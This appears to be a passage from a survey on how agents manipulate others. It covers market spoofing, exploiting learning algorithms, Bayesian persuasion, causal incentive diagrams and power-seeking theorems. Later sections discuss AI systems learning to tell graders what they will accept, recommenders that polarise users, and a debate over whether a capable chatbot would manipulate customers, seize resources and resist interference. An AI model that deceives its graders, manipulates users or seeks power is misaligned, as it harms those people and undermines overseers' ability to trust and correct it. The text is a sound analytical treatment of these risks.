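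Without followers, a speculator who buys one unit and later sells it loses λ. With followers, the speculator's purchase raises the price by λ, so the followers buy βλ units in the next period. That raises the price again, and they buy (βλ)² units in the period after. If we write *r* for βλ, a speculator who buys in period 1 and sells in period *N* earns

λ(*r* + *r*² + … + *r*ᴺ⁻¹ − 1).

The speculator profits if the followers buy more than one unit in total, because their purchases then outweigh the speculator's own sale. When *r* is below 1, their total approaches *r*/(1 − *r*) as the number of periods grows, which is greater than 1 if *r* > ½. So, given enough periods, buying once and selling once is profitable exactly when βλ > ½.

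In Ohashi's example, β is 3 and the speculator sells in period 8. With λ = 1/8, *r* is 0.375 and the speculator loses 0.05. With λ = 1/4, *r* is 0.75 and the speculator earns 0.4. With λ = 11/30, *r* is 1.1, so the followers buy more each period and the speculator earns 3.46.

The liquidity providers' pricing rule in this example is linear, constant and symmetric, so it passes the round-trip test. The speculator profits anyway because the price also reflects the followers' reaction. Applying the test to a real market therefore requires including all the effects of a trade, not just the liquidity providers' response to each order.

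Liquidity providers who know about the followers can stop the manipulation by adjusting their prices for the extra buying, even if the followers don't become any cleverer. Ohashi finds that competition among liquidity providers may not be enough to stop it, because they also need a fairly accurate estimate of how much the followers will trade.

Following trends can be reasonable if most price rises reflect real news. In that case, a speculator who starts a rise without any information misrepresents what it knows, as the uninformed buyers in Allen and Gale's model do. Ohashi builds on an older model of trend followers by De Long and colleagues (1990), in which the speculator starts the rise because it expects the asset's value to be high, but Ohashi's speculator doesn't need to expect this.

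### Learning algorithms

Many programs choose their actions by looking at which ones would have earned the most so far. Such a program's *regret* is how much more it would have earned by always playing the best single action against the same moves by its opponent. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero as the game goes on. A *mean-based* learner almost never plays an action that would have earned much less so far than the best one. Several of the most common no-regret algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which shifts probability towards actions with high past payoffs.

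Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, asked how much an optimizer can earn against a no-regret learner. Their benchmark was the optimizer's *commitment value*, or Stackelberg value. This is the most it could earn per round by announcing a strategy, which may be random, and sticking to it while the other player responds in its own interest. Under mild assumptions, an optimizer can earn almost this much against any no-regret learner by playing the same strategy every round, which the learner eventually adapts to. This involves no deception, since the learner ends up with correct expectations.

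Against a mean-based learner, the optimizer can sometimes earn more. The following game is a version of Deng and colleagues' example, with the optimizer's payoff first in each cell:

| Optimizer's action | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The optimizer would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Middle and the optimizer loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it earns at most 0 on average, so its commitment value is 0.

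Now suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds and the learner always plays whichever action would have earned it the most so far. The optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds. By then Left would have earned the learner 50, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner is playing Left. The optimizer then switches to Bottom, and Left loses 1 per round. After 50 rounds Left's total has fallen to 0 and the learner moves to Right. Middle would now be the better choice, but its total is still 450 behind and catches up only in the last round. The optimizer earns 2 in each of the remaining 450 rounds, or 0.9 per round over the whole game.

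In the first half, the optimizer creates a misleading record and still earns its commitment value of 0 per round. It also misrepresents its intentions, since the learner's choices make sense only if the future resembles the past. A learner that knew the optimizer's plan would play Middle in the second half.

The learner has no regret in this example, because it earned 0 in total and no single action, played throughout, would have earned more. But it would have earned 450 more in total if it had played Middle whenever it played Right. *Swap regret* measures how much more the learner would have earned by replacing each action with the best single substitute every time it played that action.

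Deng and colleagues proved that if the learner's average swap regret shrinks to zero, the optimizer cannot earn more than its commitment value per round in the long run. If the learner has no swap regret, Right must have been close to its best response to the optimizer's average play over the rounds in which the learner played Right. The optimizer could have committed to that average play openly, so it earned no more than its commitment value in those rounds. The same is true of the rounds in which the learner played Left or Middle.

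An optimizer also earns no more than its commitment value in the long run if the learner has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total. With two actions, a no-regret learner automatically has no swap regret.

However, protection can be slow to arrive, because a learner has little reason to correct mistakes that barely lower its own payoff, even if they greatly benefit another agent. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example. The optimizer earns 1 whenever it plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner earns a small bonus, say 0.01, by playing Right against Up. A learner with no regret would play Right, so the commitment value is 0. But a learner that still plays Left half the time has an average regret of only 0.005, while the optimizer earns 0.5 per round.

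### More players, private information and hard searches

*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) later examined whether a learner could cap the optimizer's earnings without having low swap regret.

In ordinary two-player games, having no regret is not enough to protect a learner from this kind of manipulation. The algorithms that resist it are exactly those with no swap regret, according to Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026) in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*.

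Low swap regret isn't enough to protect a learner from manipulation when players have private information or move in sequence, as in auctions and poker. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) defined a stronger version, *profile swap regret*, for a broad class of games meant to cover these cases. They proved that a learner in these games is safe from manipulation if and only if its profile swap regret shrinks to zero.

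Collina and colleagues describe an online marketplace whose owner faces many sellers, each using its own learning algorithm to set prices. Even if every seller's algorithm has no swap regret, the owner may still gain by varying its behaviour over time. The sellers can prevent this with algorithms designed to work together, but these must compute an equilibrium in every round. The researchers proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can give the same protection in all games.

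Facing several learners can also hurt the optimizer. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the optimizer earns less than its commitment value.

When one player's gain is the other's loss, the optimizer can still earn a limited amount above the value of the game. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs strategies that exceed that value by at least a constant times 1/η or η*T*, whichever is larger. *T* is the number of rounds, and η is the learner's step size, which determines how fast it reacts. If η is 1/√*T*, both terms equal √*T*. Over 10,000 rounds, the extra is then a constant times 100, or the same constant times 0.01 per round, and the amount per round shrinks as the game gets longer.

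An optimizer may also fail to find the best way to steer a learner. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies an optimizer that knows both players' payoffs and the learner's exact rule. For a broad class of mean-based learners, it shows that unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can find a sequence of actions in every game that comes within a certain fixed amount per round of the best possible payoff. The proof builds games that contain a hard network problem, in which the optimizer must choose many points, no two of them connected.

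This result shows that the optimal manipulation can differ from what an agent is likely to learn, but it offers the learner little protection because it concerns only the hardest games and the best manipulation. In the three-action game above, an optimizer that tried a few simple schedules would soon find a profitable one.

### Fully rational receivers

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a sender can gain by choosing what to reveal, even when the receiver knows the sender's goals and methods and draws the correct conclusion from everything it sees.

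"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least 50% likely. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would convict nobody with no evidence, and only the 30 guilty defendants with perfect evidence. The prosecutor instead designs an investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and must report the result truthfully. Half of the flagged defendants are guilty, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows how the investigation works and decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as with no evidence.

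Let *v*(μ) be the sender's expected payoff when the receiver believes that the defendant is guilty with probability μ. An investigation can leave the receiver with one of several beliefs, which must average to the starting belief μ₀. In the example, a starting belief of 0.3 becomes 0.5 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. In general, the sender gains if and only if some investigation makes the average of *v* over the later beliefs higher than *v*(μ₀). Equivalently, the lowest concave curve on or above the graph of *v* is strictly above it at μ₀.

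Whether this is manipulation depends on what the sender knows. A prosecutor who knows only the investigation's result and reports it misrepresents nothing, and the investigation's design is public, though self-serving. Now suppose the prosecutor knows who is guilty and flags innocent people at the same rate. For each of these 30 innocent people, the flag lowers the judge's belief in their innocence from 70% to 50%, and the prosecutor gains a conviction that a fully informed judge would refuse. As with the poker bluff, the 30 flags are manipulation by the general definition, even though the judge's beliefs are right on average.

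The prosecutor also depends on being bound by the announced rule. A prosecutor who wants every conviction and could break the rule would flag everyone, and the judge would ignore the flags.

A receiver may have to learn from experience what a sender's signals mean. *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (2024) shows that if the receiver uses a no-swap-regret learning algorithm, the sender's average payoff can exceed the best payoff against a fully rational receiver only by an amount proportional to the receiver's average swap regret. This limit can fail when the receiver has private information. Even where it holds, the sender can still influence the receiver by choosing how much its signals reveal, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor did.

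### Bluffing in a prediction market

People in a prediction market bet on whether an event will happen, and the price is an estimate of its probability. Some of these markets use an automated market maker. In a common version, a trader who moves the probability from *p* to *q* receives $100 × ln(*q*/*p*) if the event happens and $100 × ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)) if it doesn't, and pays if the amount is negative. Someone who trades only once does best by moving the probability to what they believe it is. Someone who can trade again later might profit by first misleading the other traders and then correcting the error this causes in the price.

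In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Yiling Chen and colleagues (2010) showed that whether honest betting is an equilibrium depends on how the traders' information is related. If their signals are independent once the outcome is known, as with separate noisy readings of the same fact, honest betting is the only equilibrium in a market with finitely many rounds. It is not an equilibrium if the signals are independent before the outcome is known.

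For an example of the second case, suppose that Ann and Bob each privately toss a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, then trade in a market on whether the coins match. The price starts at 52%. Ann trades, then Bob, then Ann again. Ann has heads, so she believes that a match is 60% likely. If she moves the price to 40%, as she would with tails, her first trade earns $8 less on average than if she moved it to 60%. But Bob now infers that she has tails and becomes almost certain of the wrong answer. If he moves the price to 1% or 99%, Ann earns $460 by moving it from one to the other.

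In the first case, suppose Ann and Bob each have a tip about the same event. Each tip is right 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. The price starts at 50%. Ann's tip points to yes, but she bets as if it pointed to no. This costs her $34 on average in the first trade, and she wins back only $29 by correcting Bob's price. Bluffing is less profitable here than in the coin example because Bob's own tip still gives him evidence of the truth, while he can learn almost nothing from his coin without knowing Ann's.

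### Whether more sophisticated victims remove the incentive

These receivers all respond to the signal because it is usually informative, or once was. Most orders are real, many price rises reflect news, and an opponent's past behavior often predicts its later behavior. An agent that ignored such signals couldn't be manipulated through them, but it would also learn nothing from them.

More sophisticated agents aren't always harder to manipulate. In Wang and colleagues' market, the simplest traders ignore the order book, so no spoofer can fool them directly. Traders who read the book earn more in most conditions because they use more information, but relying on it also makes them vulnerable to spoofing. Among learning algorithms, a better method does help. A learner with no swap regret eventually limits a single optimizer to its commitment value, though this may take a long time and may not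 work when there are several learners. When some traders follow trends, liquidity providers who understand what is going on can be enough to prevent manipulation.

When the other agents are fully rational, a sender can mislead them less often, but the incentive to do so remains. Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge accepts flags that are wrong half the time, since ignoring them would be no better. In Chen and colleagues' two market examples, the traders are equally rational, but bluffing is profitable in only one because of how the traders' information is related.

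Someone trying to predict manipulation therefore needs to know which signals the other agents respond to and how hard those signals are to fake. Sometimes a rough description of the other agents is enough. Deng and colleagues' optimizer can use the same sequence of moves against any mean-based learner, so a forecaster wouldn't need to know which algorithm the learner runs. Manipulation of the order book is harder to predict, because traders may change how they form beliefs once a manipulator arrives. A forecaster who looked at the market in which 58% of traders read the book would have predicted successful spoofing, but in the equilibrium that followed, no traders read it.

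## Reading incentives from causal diagrams

A forecaster often knows what can affect what in an environment without knowing by how much. Orders on an exchange affect other traders' beliefs, for example, and those beliefs affect prices, but both effects are hard to measure. AI safety researchers have worked out how much one can infer about an agent's incentives from the connections alone. They draw the connections in a *causal influence diagram*, which has three types of node:

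- A *chance node*, usually a circle, stands for a quantity in the environment, such as a price.
- A *decision node*, a square, stands for the agent's choice.
- A *utility node*, a diamond, stands for what the agent is trying to maximise.

An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the arrow points into a decision node, it means that the agent sees the first node's value before it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

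The diagram contains no numbers. A complete model adds a rule for each chance and utility node that computes its value from the nodes pointing to it and some randomness. The agent's policy is the rule for the decision node. Many models fit the same diagram.

### The path criterion

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an *instrumental control incentive*. Roughly, an agent has one on a variable *X* if its decision's effect on *X* changes its utility.

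To make this exact, suppose the agent follows an optimal policy and earns utility *U*. Now imagine that *X* takes the value it would have had under some other decision *d*, while everything else still responds to the decision the agent really made. Write *U*ᵈ for the utility in this imagined case, and *s* for what the agent saw before deciding. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every optimal policy, some *d* and some possible *s* give

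E[*U*ᵈ | *s*] ≠ E[*U* | *s*].

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer has an incentive on attendance, because the decision affects attendance and attendance affects results. Illness also affects results, but the lecturer has no incentive on it because they can't control it. An older definition, from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), required only that control would be useful. Carey and colleagues point out that, by that definition, a chess program always has an incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program has no way to cause it.

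Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one model that fits the diagram has the incentive.

The path is necessary because without it *U*ᵈ always equals *U*. If no arrows lead from the decision to *X*, *X* has the same value whatever the agent decides. If none lead from *X* to utility, changing *X* doesn't change utility.

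One model with the incentive is enough to show that a path is also sufficient. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every later node on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The best policy chooses 1 and earns 1. If *X* had the value it takes when the agent chooses 0, the later nodes would copy that 0 and the agent would earn nothing.

### A recommender

Suppose a recommender system earns utility from clicks, and the posts it shows affect the user's later opinions:

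posts → later opinions → later clicks → utility

The path runs through the user's later opinions, so the diagram admits an incentive to influence them. It admits no such incentive for the user's original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from the decision.

For example, the recommender might first show either a balanced post, which has a 50% chance of a click, or a polarising one, which has a 40% chance, and then show ten ordinary posts. Suppose a moderate user clicks on five of the ordinary posts and a polarised user on eight. The expected total is then 8.4 clicks if the recommender starts with the polarising post and 5.5 if it starts with the balanced one, so the best policy is to polarise the user. If the user's opinions stayed moderate, starting with the polarising post would give only 5.4 clicks, fewer than starting with the balanced one. The recommender therefore has an incentive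 to influence the user's later opinions.

If polarised users click on only three of the ten posts, the best policy is to show the balanced post and earn 5.5. The same policy would have earned 3.5 if the user's opinions had been polarised, so there is still an incentive, but now it is to keep the user moderate. If both kinds of user click on five posts, there is no incentive. All three cases fit the same diagram, so the diagram doesn't show the direction or size of the incentive. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot be used to compare the strength of different incentives.

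### The spoofing diagram

A trader wants to sell five units and is deciding whether to add a large buy order that it intends to cancel. The decision affects profit in three ways:

orders → other traders' beliefs → sale price → profit

orders → accidental fills → profit

orders → fines → profit

The diagram allows for an incentive to influence other traders' beliefs. Suppose the large order raises the sale price by 2, for a gain of 10, while accidental fills cost 3 on average and the expected fine is 4. Spoofing then earns 3 more than selling honestly, so the best policy is to spoof. If the expected fine rises to 8, spoofing loses 1 and the best policy is to sell honestly. But the incentive to influence beliefs remains, because the honest trader would earn 10 more if others held the beliefs the spoof order would have produced. So an instrumental control incentive on beliefs can exist even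 when the best policy is never to spoof.

To find the best policy, one needs to know how strong each arrow is, and the conditions that economists have studied in markets supply much of this:

| Arrow | What determines its strength |
|---|---|
| Orders → beliefs | How many traders read the order book, and how often large orders are genuine |
| Beliefs → sale price | Liquidity |
| Sale price → profit | Units for sale, plus any outside position |
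| Orders → accidental fills | How exposed the order is, and how fast the trader can cancel it |
| Orders → fines | The chance of detection and the size of the penalty |

If the effects are proportional, one can multiply them along the path. Suppose the large order raises other traders' estimates of the asset's value by 4, and each point of increase in those estimates raises the price by 0.5. Selling five units then gains 4 × 0.5 × 5 = 10. A fine of 8 would remove most of that gain, but it is negligible if the trader also holds a contract that pays the market price on 1,000 units, because the total gain is then 2,010.

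The results on round trips also show whether an incentive the diagram allows actually exists. The diagram has a path from trades through prices to profit under any price-impact rule. When impact is permanent, linear and symmetric, a trader with no other holdings can't improve on not trading, and prices don't affect a trader who doesn't trade, so there is no instrumental control incentive on prices. If sales have half the impact of purchases, as in the earlier example, a trader limited to one round trip of four units maximizes profit by buying and selling all four, which gains 4. The gain would have been zero if the price had not responded to the trades, so this trader does have the incentive.

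Outside finance, *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) makes a similar comparison for people who can mislead a regulator about how willing they are to choose a sustainable option. It weighs what they gain by changing the incentives the regulator offers against what they lose by acting out a false profile.

### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by what an agent would do if an outcome were guaranteed. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were guaranteed, Bob would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy it.

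Formally, an agent that follows policy π intends a set of outcomes *Y* if some alternative policy π′ satisfies

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′, with *Y* fixed as it would be under π],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The full definition also allows the agent to intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others.

The spoofer who faces an expected fine of 4 intends to change other traders' beliefs, because if those beliefs were going to change anyway, selling honestly would earn 7 more than spoofing by avoiding the fills and the fine. The spoofer doesn't intend the accidental fills, because if they were going to happen anyway, spoofing would still make a net gain of 3, while an honest trader would lose the 3 that the fills cost.

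This definition also helps determine what a market maker intends when it would welcome a fill. Suppose posting the large order costs 2, the chance of a fill is worth 5, and the change in beliefs is worth 1. The market maker would post the order for the fill alone but not for the change in beliefs alone, so only the fill is intended. If the change in beliefs is worth 4, both are intended, because either alone would justify the order.

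Ward and colleagues proved that the path criterion for intention is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive. Their results also show that specifying every probability and payoff may not be enough to predict what an agent does. In one example, a recommender earns 1 whenever a user watches something, and the user watches anything that matches their taste or is addictive. Matching the user's taste and always showing addictive content are therefore equally good policies for the recommender.

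They also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the agent's goals, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. It is hard to guarantee an outcome without changing something else. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but someone applying the test naively would conclude that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user. The test also works only on an agent that already exists, whereas the formal definition can be applied to a computed best policy before training.

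### Deception

*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion. Persuasion gives the target information or arguments to reason with, deception feeds it false information, and coercion threatens to make it worse off. An investor who publishes a sound analysis and one who spreads a false rumour both profit through the same causal path, from publication to other investors' beliefs to price. Telling them apart requires comparing what each investor publishes with what that investor believes.

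Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make this comparison for answers to questions. An answer is *truthful* if it is correct, and *honest* if it is the one the agent itself considers most likely. Combining this with the definition of intention, we can say that an agent deceives another when it intends the other to believe something that the agent itself considers less likely than some alternative. This works well for statements, but an order to buy doesn't answer a question, so we must first decide what the order leads others to believe, as in the general definition of manipulation.

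*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) describes a game in which deception works through actions. The defender is usually strong but occasionally weak. It either defends or retreats, and an attacker then decides whether to attack. The defender's best policy is always to defend, because the attacker attacks only after a retreat. If the attacker were certain not to attack, a weak defender would retreat, so the defender intends to prevent the attack by looking strong. Like Allen and Gale's uninformed buyer, the weak defender succeeds by behaving exactly as a strong one would.

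Training can reward deception even when nobody wants it to. Suppose an engineer grades an AI system's judgements about whether code is correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the grader makes mistakes the system can learn to predict, every sufficiently capable system learns to give the answers the grader will accept. If the grader makes no mistakes during training but would make some later, an honest system and one that predicts the grader earn the same reward, so feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee that training produces the honest one.

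### Several decisions and several agents

The path criterion covers diagrams with one decision. It still applies to many systems that act repeatedly, because the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision. A diagram can also show each step separately. In a recommender diagram that Carroll and colleagues discuss, each post affects the user's later states, and those states affect later rewards, so the system has an incentive to make users easier to please.

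A causal diagram can represent the real environment or the problem that training solves, and whoever draws it must choose between them. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) points out that the two may differ. Suppose a recommender's posts change users' opinions, but training credits each post only with the immediate click it gets. A diagram of the environment would include a path through users' later opinions, which a diagram of the training problem would leave out. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) makes the related point that an incentive has no effect on an agent if it isn't part of the agent's decision problem.

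The spoofing diagram treats other traders' beliefs as a chance node with a fixed rule, but traders can stop reading the order book, as they did in some of Wang and colleagues' simulated markets. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by giving each agent its own decision and utility nodes. It also adds a node for each agent's policy, with arrows showing which policies depend on which. These arrows can form loops, because the spoofer's best policy depends on how many traders read the book, and reading the book is worthwhile only if spoofing is rare enough.

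Such a game may have several equilibria, so one may need to check a claim about incentives in each one. For example, Chakraborty and Yilmaz prove that under their conditions every equilibrium contains manipulation. One could not derive this from the diagram alone, because the theorem depends on the number of trading periods and the probabilities of different trades.

### Agents that change what people want

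So far, the utility node has computed utility by a fixed rule. In practice, many AI systems are rewarded for pleasing people and can change what those people like. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on a person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can alter.

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob's rating of each action depends on his state at the time:

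| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

If the system maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them, doing nothing for two steps earns 20 and showing him conspiracy theories earns 0. Over three steps, the totals are 30 and 100, so the best policy is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases with two states of mind where the change is permanent. If the long-run average reward is higher after the change, a system with a long enough planning horizon has an incentive to cause it.

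A shorter planning horizon isn't always safer. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will use it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

One could instead judge every action by Bob's original preferences. This protects him if he starts in his original state, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep him one even if he later changes his mind. Judging by his final preferences is worse, because the best policy is then to show him conspiracy theories, even with a horizon of one step.

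The same numbers describe an AI personal trainer that can nudge Diana to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but is glad of them once she has exercised. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to what happened to Bob, although the two cases are mathematically identical. A rule that uses only the structure and the numbers therefore can't allow one and forbid the other. One of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare allows influence only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. In both cases, it requires the system to do nothing.

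*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences from what they would have been under a baseline policy. These limits would restrict the trainer as much as the system that influences Bob.

A system can also change people without an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that earns reward only for acting randomly. No path runs from users' preferences to its reward, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them, but its random actions may still change what users want. This is not manipulation by the general definition, because the system gains nothing from the change.

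## The argument that any capable optimizer will manipulate

A causal diagram can show that misleading others might serve an agent's goal. A much stronger claim is that any capable optimizer will end up misleading others, whatever its goal. That claim needs five premises:

1. The environment contains a gainful manipulation.
2. The best policy for the agent's goal uses it.
3. The same is true of most other goals the agent might have.
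4. A capable optimizer gets close to the best policy.
5. Nothing in the objective, the penalties or the optimizer's starting point rules the manipulation out.

Only a forecaster who doesn't know the optimizer's goal needs the third premise. For a trading program built to maximise profit, the other four premises are enough.

### Gainful but not best

The first premise is false in some narrow settings. A program that can only trade one asset, in a market with permanent, linear and symmetric price impact, cannot profit from any round trip. The premise is hard to deny when an agent can talk to people or trade in many markets, because it is true if the agent can profitably mislead even one person.

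The second premise is easier to get wrong because it compares manipulation with everything else the agent could do. Suppose a trader has enough capital to place one large spoof order or to post honest quotes on both sides of the book, but can't do both at once. Spoofing earns 4 an hour and honest quoting earns 6. Spoofing is gainful because it beats doing nothing, but the best policy never uses it. With twice the capital, the trader could do both and earn 10 an hour, so the best policy would include spoofing. A rich agent may therefore manipulate in a market where a poor one with the same goal would not.

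Future business can also make honesty the better choice. A dealer can earn 1 a day from a client by quoting honestly, or gain 10 once by misleading the client and then lose the account. If the client returns each day with probability δ, honest dealing earns an expected total of 1/(1 − δ), which is more than 10 when δ is above 0.9. But if the dealer knows which day will be the client's last, the dealer earns the most by being honest until that day and then misleading the client.

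An environment may also have several optimal policies. In Kuhn's poker game, some of the first player's optimal strategies involve bluffing and others don't. We can predict that an optimal policy will manipulate only if all the optimal policies do.

### What most goals have in common

Someone who doesn't know an agent's goal can still ask what most goals would lead it to do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. Their agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. They hold the states and the possible moves between them fixed, and ask which moves are best under most reward functions.

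In one of their examples, the agent can begin in three ways:

- It can leave through an exit, after which it stays in one state for good.
- It can go left, to a pair of states A and B. It can stay in A as long as it likes, but from B it must return to A.
- It can go right, to a pair of states C and D, and stay in either.

If left is best under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of the matching right-hand states makes right best, because the agent can do on the right everything it could do on the left. Each reward function that favours left therefore has a counterpart that favours right. The reverse isn't always true. A reward function that gives equal reward to B and D, and none to other states, favours right because the agent can stay in D but can visit B only every other step. Swapping the rewards leaves this function unchanged, so it has no counterpart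 that favours left.

Turner and colleagues define the *power* of a state as how well the agent can do from there on, averaged over many possible goals. In symbols,

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)],

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, *V*(*s*) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to each step relative to the one before. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step.

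Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent is so patient that it cares only about its long-run average. The three first moves then compare as follows:

| First move | Power it leads to | Share of goals for which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 0.50 | 24% |
| Left | 0.58 | 29% |
| Right | 0.67 | 47% |

Going right is best for more goals than either alternative, but for fewer than half of all goals. This pattern also depends on how much the agent values later rewards. An agent that cares only about the next step has no tendency to go right, because each first move leads to one new state, and all three states are equally likely to have the highest reward.

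Agents do not always hold on to power, either. For example, an agent might start in a state where it can stay or move permanently to one of four others. The starting state has the most power, because the agent can still go anywhere from it. But if the five rewards are random, one of the other four states has the highest reward 80% of the time, and a patient agent then moves there at once and gives up its remaining options. In the same way, an agent might build up a reputation for honesty and then use it up on a single lie.

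### From power to influence over others

Manipulation does not appear in the theorem. Other agents are represented only in the rules that determine which state follows which, so they cannot adapt to what the agent does. Whether the theorem favours misleading them depends on whether this leaves the agent with more or fewer options.

Suppose a trader can leave others alone, which keeps a price at 100, or mislead them into moving it to 96 or 104. If each price is equally likely to be the trader's favourite, misleading others is best for two thirds of goals. Now suppose misleading others gets the trader banned from the exchange, so it still leads to only two outcomes, while honest trading leads to ten. If each of the twelve outcomes is equally likely to be the trader's favourite, misleading others is best for one sixth of goals.

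Turner and a commenter argued on an online forum about a case where the number of options never changes. A chatbot talks to a customer, and the state of its environment is the complete text of the conversation so far. The conversation continues even if the customer stops replying. The commenter thought that a sufficiently capable chatbot would manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner disagreed, because nothing that happens in the outside world can increase or reduce this chatbot's ability to produce text, so it has no power to gain or lose. Turner argued that whether manipulation is optimal depends on the environment's structure, and that it isn't enough for the environment to be complicated and contain other actors.

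For example, suppose the chatbot sends one of two messages on each of three turns. There are eight possible conversations, and four begin with each message. If the chatbot's goal is equally likely to rank any of the eight first, each opening message is best for half of all goals, even if one of the messages is a lie that would ruin the customer.

The commenter replied that the chatbot had a particular goal, to get the customer to pay as much as possible. Turner answered that this showed an incentive to manipulate under one goal, while the dispute was about most goals. Both points seem right, but the commenter's matters more for a forecast. A company that deploys a sales chatbot knows roughly what it is rewarding, so the forecaster can skip the third premise and ask whether the best way to earn that reward involves deceiving customers.

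The commenter also objected more generally that a log of everything the agent does can be added to any environment. No two sequences of actions then lead to the same state, so the environment has the same branching shape as the conversation, and all states have equal power. It would be strange if a log that changes nothing else removed the agent's reasons to seek resources. Turner accepted that the tendency disappears for most goals in the enlarged environment, because a goal can now reward any sequence of actions. But people usually give agents goals about the world, not about a log, and Turner still expected the tendency to appear for those goals.

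The third premise therefore depends on which goals we count and how likely we think each one is, and the map of states doesn't determine either. The commenter suggested giving simple goals more weight. Turner agreed that the theory could allow this but doubted that it would restore the tendency in the conversation example.

Philosophers have raised related doubts. In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow finds that rational agents with randomly chosen desires lean towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve their current desires and keep more choices open, but finds no general bias towards acquiring resources or improving themselves. The bias towards leaving less to chance could work for or against manipulation, because misleading people may make them more predictable but also risks discovery. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, David Thorstad argues that the leading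 theorems fall well short of establishing that AI systems would disempower humanity.

Turner's remark about the goals people choose partly answers worries about random goals. It also makes the argument less general, because it replaces a theorem about most goals with a judgement about the goals developers are likely to pick.

### How close training gets

The argument concerns optimal policies, and a trained policy may be quite different. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which discusses whether AI systems would resist shutdown, cites Turner's argument that trained policies do not, in general, optimise reward.

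Some later results rely less on optimality. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2022 result by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli about *retargetable* decision-makers, which can be aimed at many goals by changing their settings. Suppose four of five outcomes lie behind a door, and a system can be set to pursue any of the five. Most settings then send the system through the door, even if it is a mediocre optimizer. The fourth premise can therefore rest on a weaker assumption, but the result still counts settings as if developers chose among them without regard to what the settings do.

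A policy can also come close to the best score without behaving like the best policy. In Wang and colleagues' simulated market with 28 traders, the trader that could spoof earned almost 98% as much without spoofing as with it, so an optimizer that reached 97% of the higher profit might never spoof. With 65 traders, honest trading earned about 92% as much, so an honest optimizer would fall further short of the higher profit.

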